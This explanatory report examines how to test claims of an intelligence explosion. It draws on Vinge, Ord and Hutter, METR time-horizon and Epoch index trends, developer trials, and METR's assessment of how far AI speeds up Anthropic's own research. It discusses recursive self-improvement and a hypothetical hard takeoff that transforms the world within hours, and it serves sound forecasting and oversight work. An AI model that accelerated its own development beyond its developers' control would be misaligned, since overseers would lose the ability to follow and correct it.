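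Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a scenario in which software is the bottleneck. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", projects that try to use increasingly powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can exploit them, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's Law then ends, perhaps long before it reaches a physical limit. Data storage and other simple, regular hardware stagnate last, leaving huge databases without the software to use them properly.

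In his September 2005 talk, Vinge suggested a formula for this outcome, in which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to that maximum, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

Failures of this kind would also be evidence against Good's model, because its loop needs machines that can do design work. They would not affect the horizon claim, which is about what happens if smarter minds come to exist.

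In "Signs of the Singularity" (*IEEE Spectrum*, June 2008), Vinge warned that "using trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment", but he kept his 2030 deadline, barring catastrophes. He also borrowed Hanson's image of the tasks that only people can do as a continent that rising water had reduced to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s, and asked whether any of the islands was safe. Forecasters can count the tasks that remain, but they can infer little from that count about how fast machines will take over more of them.

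These signs help only if there is time to see them. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might come without obvious precursors, or with no more warning than an avalanche. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his 2008 scenario, in which a research group tries variations on a general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how quickly malicious software can spread and partly on how humans rose above other animals. Neither shows that an AI could redesign itself in hours. Malicious software spreads by copying itself, without becoming more capable, and the rise of humans took many thousands of years.

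### What the strong horizon leaves untestable

In his 2007 talk, Vinge said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". This claim predicts no growth rate, date or outcome, so only a successful forecast of those events could contradict it.

Even that might not settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to tell whether we have passed the boundary. In a 2008 article, Vinge mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that we might not notice the singularity happening. Vinge thought this most likely if people, networks and databases together formed a superhuman being, since there might be no explicit evidence of one. A defender of the strong claim could then explain away any good forecast by saying that the boundary still lay ahead.

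The claim is hard to refute for a second reason. People can score a forecast only if they understand events well enough to say whether it came true. If the world after the boundary were largely incomprehensible to us, we could score only simple questions, such as how much electricity the machines use. Successful forecasts on those questions would refute "completely unknowable", but a defender could answer that those questions were never the ones that mattered.

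Forecasters could remove the first loophole by agreeing in advance which achievements will count as smarter-than-human intelligence. They could also record forecasts on questions ranging from electricity use to the new technologies that AI will invent. This would properly test the weak claim, but it would test the strong claim only if its defenders accepted the terms before seeing the results.

Vinge (2010) similarly thought that people had learned nothing more since 1993 about the world after the singularity, but that what the approach to it would look like "should be a more tractable question".

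### Why the data may not decide

Most of the table's predictions about growth assume that compute and staff stay fixed, but AI developers keep adding both. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for chips, spending and algorithms, effective compute doubles about every 3.4 months. If spending grew fourfold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the doubling time would fall to 2.9 months without any help from AI. A real feedback loop could also go unnoticed if AI sped up research just as developers ran short of money or chips.

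Even a clear acceleration says little about where growth is heading. Ord imagines an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure follows

A = exp(0.05t²)

where t is the time in months and A starts at 1. After a year A is about 1,300 times its starting level, and it stays finite at every later date. But a curve from the standard growth equation with rates of about 12%, 17% and 30% at the same three points would reach infinity some six weeks after the last one. Anyone whose measurements could be off by three percentage points could not tell the two apart.

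Growth measurements alone can't show which model is right, so Ord suggests also tracking how the returns to research are changing and how far generation times can fall.

#### The choice of scale

Whether progress looks explosive also depends on the units. On a logarithmic scale, Ord's example becomes 0.05t², and its monthly growth rate falls from 200% to 100% to 67% over the same three points. One analyst could correctly report that growth is speeding up while another correctly reports that it is slowing down. There is often no agreement about which scale is natural for AI capabilities.

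If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore finds that the test for singular growth depends much less on the choice of scale than the test for super-exponential growth does. But a finite set of measurements can't establish that growth is singular.

Other changes of scale can create an infinity. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess and gives perfect play an intelligence of 1. A program that improves steadily reaches 1 in finite time without an explosion. If we instead measure 1/(1 − I), where I is intelligence on the original scale, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and perfect play scores infinity. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

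METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, with hours measured by how long the work takes a person. Its chance of getting through an hour without one rises by three percentage points a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through an hour | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
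| 50% time horizon | 6.6 hours | 9.6 hours | 17 hours | 69 hours | Infinite |

The horizon grows by 45% in the first year, 78% in the second and 306% in the third, and then becomes infinite, even though reliability rises in a straight line and no feedback is involved. Real tasks are less uniform than this, but the arithmetic shows why a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially is, by itself, weak evidence of a feedback loop.

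Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. An AI could reach it and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less compute. An infinite horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the generation time, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not how quickly it works.

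### Insiders and outsiders

What people observe may also depend on whether they are part of the explosion. Hutter imagines a society of software minds that keeps gaining computing power, and compares what its members would notice with what biological humans would see from outside.

If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders' minds and their virtual surroundings equally, they might notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power goes into creating more minds instead, no individual becomes any smarter. The society may invent things faster, but Hutter doubts that larger groups are reliably more intelligent.

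The outsiders would first see thinking speed up, and possibly some increase in intelligence. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record more than coarse statistics. Even a good recording might be unreadable, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

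An intelligence explosion should be observable if AI research still works as it does now, although Hutter concludes that it might not be. The AIs doing the research would have to train models on physical chips, which don't speed up just because the AIs think faster, so each experiment would seem to them to take longer and longer. Outsiders could also watch the machines' demand for materials and energy. They couldn't miss what Hutter calls an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers.

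Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with fixed computing power, even if algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this, but it is a testable disagreement with the feedback model. If AI progress kept accelerating without additional compute, that would be evidence against his view and for a feedback loop above the threshold, whether gradual or sudden.

In Hutter's account, outsiders would first see the speed-up Good predicted and later lose the ability to follow events, as Vinge predicted. They might never lose it entirely if intelligence has an upper limit and people are already fairly close to it, because they could replay the machines' history in slow motion and eventually understand it. He doubts that people are that close to the limit, but says he can't rule it out.

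## Is measured AI capability growing faster than before?

People outside the AI companies can track AI capability mainly through METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, which is evidence against exponential growth at a single constant rate. But a feedback loop above the threshold should make growth keep speeding up, and until mid-2026 the index looks more like it sped up once and then grew steadily. Scores from autumn 2026 may show a second speed-up, though the evidence is still thin.

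### The time horizon since 2019

In March 2025, METR estimated that the longest time horizon of any AI system had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, remeasured 14 systems, and published the results as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals, where it gives them.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, suite 1.1 | Growth in a year, suite 1.1 |
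|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time is shorter for periods that start later. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in pace around 2024, because the three periods overlap and end on the same date.

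The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because its new task suite gave different results for systems it had already tested. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 57% and 35% lower than before, while GPT-5's was 55% higher, so the measured growth between them was faster. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It still considers the new suite an improvement, partly because it has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

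A later chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The second figure has barely changed, so the first systems of 2026 did not noticeably speed up the trend. However, a fit over three years responds slowly to its last few points and would not show a speed-up that had only just begun.

### Why the suite runs out at about 16 hours

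The curve that METR fits to an AI's results has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h reliably, METR needs tasks much longer than h as well as shorter ones, but its suite has none longer than 30 hours. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest.

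If a system completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR (2026) illustrated this in March with Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The formula can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon to nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

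Leaving out the few tasks whose contents are public reduced the same horizon by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

Human timings add more uncertainty. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed task lengths are especially likely to be overestimates, which makes the best systems' horizons look too long. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

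Errors of this kind affect the newest systems most, so they could make growth appear to have accelerated recently. But they can't account for the rise since 2023. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Opus 4.6's is nearly eight doublings longer. Reducing the Opus 4.6 estimate by 30% would remove only half a doubling.

METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours in May 2026, together with a measurement of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It has since listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent systems for which it has no estimate. The series is therefore least reliable for the period in which a second speed-up would appear. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

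### One break or a continuous curve?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is not limited by the length of its longest task, so it can continue as long as Epoch AI finds hard enough benchmarks. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models without this ability. Five points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling about every 130 days.

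Epoch AI tested this description against others in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability:

- the index itself,
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon,
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, and
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a system gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. This is fairer than picking the curve closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can match past data well and still forecast badly.

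On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this means that exponential growth was followed by faster exponential growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

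After a single break, doubling times should stay constant at the new pace, whereas a loop above the threshold would keep shortening them. But if developers found several new methods in quick succession, the resulting series of breaks would be hard to distinguish from a loop.

The tests can't fully separate these possibilities. Several faster-than-linear curves did nearly as well as the two lines on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not pin down a growth rate. Six months is also a short time in which to detect an acceleration. If the index's pace rose gradually from 14 to 17 points a year over twelve months, the score after six months would be about 0.4 points above the straight line, while the uncertainty in a recent score is around three points in either direction.

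Epoch AI's estimates of the break have also changed. An earlier analysis found that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about eight points a year to about 15, and that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The index estimate used scores back to December 2021 that Epoch AI considers highly uncertain. Epoch AI looks for a single breakpoint but acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a hyperbola did, but its data ended in March 2025, only six months after the first reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't settle whether growth has accelerated.

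The highest score on the index rose at 14.8 points a year between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. There was no obvious acceleration after the break, though a loop that shortened each doubling by a few percent could go undetected in numbers like these.

The speed-up may not extend to every kind of task. The three measures that show it consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers. Agreement between measures that favour checkable tasks does not show that the speed-up was general.

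### Has 2026 left the trend?

The straight line predicted that a new record in the second week of November 2026 would score about 168, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which had been released two days earlier. That score is at the upper edge of the range and about five months ahead of the line. The previous record, 169 for GPT-6 Astra, was well inside the range. A week after the newsletter, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2.

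If the old trend had continued, each new record would have about a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the range, and the chance that at least one of several records would come close to the edge is higher. Small score revisions also matter. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one of Epoch AI's earlier analyses and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. A shift of that size would put Fable 5.2 just inside or just outside the range, depending on its direction.

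The public scores give these approximate rates:

| Highest score of | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 15 |
| Any developer | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 15 |
| Any developer | Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 15 |
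| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 |

The figure of 27 covers only five months and depends heavily on the last score. Anthropic's increase is based on a longer record, and METR found almost the same ratio with better access. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining progress at Anthropic, using the company's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

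Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including systems from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to choose between these explanations.

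In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist objects that the 2024 speed-up in the overall record was really a speed-up in OpenAI's results, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Anthropic, which had been improving slightly faster before its speed-up, then caught up and began to set the records. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up could have come from the same change in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier, without any new feedback from AI.

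The growth rate of an industry total can rise even if no company's does, when a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

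Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the scores up to the summer well. It fits the autumn scores less well, because OpenAI's pace also seems to have risen then, from about 15 points a year to 19. If Anthropic had only been catching up, OpenAI's pace should not have changed. But the apparent increase depends on a single November score, and most of it would disappear if that score were three points lower.

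*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph to allow for the arrival of Mythos, a larger class of system than Anthropic's previous flagships. METR had argued against the explanation that capability jumped and then kept growing at the old rate. dprkay says a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. With so few points, a jump is hard to tell apart from a steeper slope, so some of the 1.9 may come from a one-off increase in size that Anthropic can't repeat every year.

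### The price of a fixed score

Capability growth also shows up as a lower cost for the same result. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every 14 weeks.

The cost of reaching a particular score can fall much faster than 13-fold a year. Reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold reduction. At 13-fold a year, the cost would fall about 47-fold in 18 months.

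A falling price lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same budget, but it isn't a measure of algorithmic efficiency because it also reflects cheaper chips, competition and the profit margins companies choose. Even a steep average rate of decline doesn't show acceleration, because Epoch AI would have to find that the rate had risen over time.

### How much of the growth is software?

Developers have trained their systems with more compute almost every year, and some of the rise in both series would have happened without a single new idea. Genewein and colleagues' growth factors allow a rough division, with 3.75-fold a year coming from chips and spending and threefold from algorithms. Growth factors multiply, so the way to divide them is by their logarithms:

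software's share = log 3 / log(3 × 3.75) = 45%

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth of METR's time horizon between compute and software, and attributed 46% to software. The close agreement is a little misleading, because software's share depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Estimates range from about threefold to about tenfold a year, and at tenfold, software's share would be 64%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that sources disagree about this rate by an order of magnitude, more than about any other input to the paper's calculation.

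Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure tracks how well a small, old type of system predicts text. They point out that a fuller account would include what systems can do with their training and how the gains change with scale.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in the Anthropic result, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If so, software must account for all of the extra speed, and its rate of progress must have more than doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the increase at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.

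Genewein and colleagues' figures lead to a similar answer. At their rates, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, a 127-fold increase. Training compute would still contribute only a factor of 3.75, so software would have to contribute a factor of 34, which is a little over three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. A 34-fold annual gain is more than three times the highest of the usual estimates. Either software progress at Anthropic has become extraordinarily fast or a point on the index now represents less effective compute than it used to, and the public scores can't show which.

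### Gains that depend on scale

Treating compute and software as separate causes has a deeper problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started with an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small systems with and without the period's main inventions, and used estimates from other research for the inventions they had not tested. Together, the inventions accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

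Most of the missing efficiency came from inventions whose advantage grows with compute. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small training runs and grows in larger ones.

Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who trains with a thousand times as much compute will find the new design 16 times as efficient as the old one. Efficiency appears to have risen eightfold since the small run, although nobody has invented anything new.

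If much of past algorithmic progress was like this, its historical rate overstates what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case that matters for self-sustaining acceleration. They would have to find improvements that work at their existing scale. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth in compute.

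## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. This alone doesn't show that Good's loop is running, because the loop requires AI itself to cause much of the speedup, and a company can also speed up by hiring people, buying chips or changing its training methods. Randomised trials are the strongest evidence of AI's contribution, but they are small and go out of date quickly. Companies' own figures are more recent but much harder to check. Together they suggest that AI has made some coding and experimental work at Anthropic several times faster and now causes most of the company's speedup, although the best evidence about the cause is secret.

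### Trials with developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

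The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of today's. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR then ran a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. Developers who run several AI agents at once are also hard to time. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, but fewer people will agree to work without AI as it improves.

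### Designing experiments

Both trials concerned ordinary software development. AI researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI does this, using eight research problems on topics such as selecting training data and training language models. An AI model or a human expert describes an experiment in words. A separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.

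For each problem, models and experts each had 120 hours in total, with 40 hours of computation on one H100 (a data-centre chip). The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

The researchers then compared how much chip time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

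This comparison measures only one skill. Both sides had the same AI to write their code, so the multiplier excludes any gain from faster coding. It also excludes the ability to find a problem worth solving, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But their final scores, measured against the experts' and ignoring chip time, doubled about every 14.6 months, with no significant break. Both can be true because a small gain in score can save a lot of chip time. Suppose each doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert finishes at 1. A model that finishes at 1.1 reached the expert's score in half the chip time, and one that finishes at 1.2 reached it in a quarter. If scores rise at a constant percentage rate, each further 0.1 comes sooner than the last,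 so the multiplier doubles ever faster.

This may explain only part of the change, because Jaffe and Sherburn found a sharp break in the multiplier rather than a gradual speed-up. If chips are the bottleneck for research, the multiplier is the more relevant measure. Still, the results don't show that the models' best solutions are improving faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions. Most combined known methods, so these problems may not require invention. The strongest experts were better than the models at recognising chance results. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment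 to check its result.

Real research also seldom comes with a reliable score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to use the scoring rule, so these figures may understate how well the models did relative to people.

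Companies' own tests show a similar contrast between tidy and messy problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures on the company's own use of AI. These figures are useful because they describe work at a leading AI company, but most of the measures have no control group.

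| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80%, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Counts lines of code regardless of their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, so it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times the output they would have without AI | Relies on people's own estimates |
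| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Choosing the next step at 129 points in research sessions | Claude's choice beat the human's 64% of the time | Uses only moments when the human's choice had room for improvement |

Anthropic acknowledges all these weaknesses. It also warns that the 52-fold gain is not a speed-up of real training. The test is more useful for comparing models, because every model starts from the same code and must pass the same checks. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast.

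The 64% result comes from moments Anthropic selected because a researcher had taken a detour, so it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were like those in the first test. The improvement over time is more informative. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 had won only 51% of the original comparisons.

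Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

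Some of the additional code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But if Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to those errors for that long, the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

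None of these measures shows which parts of research AI has taken over. Epoch AI has made a first attempt to track this by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgements, but repeating them would show whether automation is spreading to new kinds of work or only increasing within coding.

### What workers and budgets suggest

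Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. In the median estimates, AI made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Both can be correct, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would not have spent a week on it without AI. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026.

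The Anthropic staff's fourfold estimate is higher, but they answered a different question and had early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time, so these numbers don't reliably measure the gain. The upward trend is better evidence, provided that people haven't also begun to overestimate more.

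How companies use their chips is another clue. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI did not report the starting or ending share, but the starting share must have been 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI's staff find AI much more useful than before, since those chips could have run experiments instead. But the benefit could have grown much less than the compute.

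### From faster coding to faster progress

Even a perfect measure of how much AI speeds up coding would not show how much faster AI capability grows. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. Tasks that took 100 hours now take 65, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute are equally important. If the number of chips is fixed, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of research labour, so 1.5 times the labour makes software progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Capability also depends on training compute. If software accounts for 45% of capability growth, as the Google DeepMind report's growth factors imply, capability grows only about 11% faster.

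The same steps can be followed in reverse, from a doubling of capability growth to the research labour it would take.

| Pace compared with before | If coding becomes 8 times as fast | If capability growth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.5 times | About 10 times |
| Software progress | 1.24 times | 3.2 times |
| Capability growth | 1.11 times | 2 times |

The steps that AI can't speed up limit the overall gain, so AI must speed up at least nine-tenths of the job to increase research labour tenfold. If AI alone caused a doubling at Anthropic, it must therefore be doing far more than writing code.

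Using a slightly different method, Cotra reaches a similar estimate, that sustaining a doubled pace of capability growth would take a roughly tenfold gain in labour. A four- to ninefold gain would be enough at first, but keeping up the faster pace takes more because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner while the human staff grows no faster than before. Her tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from using unreleased models. She stresses that a tenfold gain is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

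The agreement between the two numbers is encouraging but weak evidence, because one depends on an assumed square root and the other on the kind of self-report that developers got wrong in 2025. The required gain in labour would also be smaller if AI made better use of the chips. In the same model, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would reduce that gain from about tenfold to about 4.5-fold.

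Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain in research labour from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Every model Kwa considered implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. That is higher than the 1.5 in the example because Anthropic produced eight times as much code, while the researcher in the example writes code eight times as fast but produces only about 1.5 times as much. Kwa's result depends on new code being as good and as concise, line for line, as the old code, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

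### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct attempt to connect AI assistance with capability growth. Between August and October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny. Other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If Anthropic is now improving at 1.9 times its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be improving at nearly 1.2 times that pace without AI's contribution. AI would therefore be making capability growth about 1.6 times as fast. AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, so its total effect could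 be larger.

These calculations look more precise than they are. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, or 3 times. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

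Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

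The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy, under which a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI counts as dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

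Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He argues that a single jump when Mythos arrived could explain the data from public models alone, but not the data that includes the internal ones. That would help to show that the acceleration is continuing, though outsiders can't test the internal models.

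### Do the gains compound?

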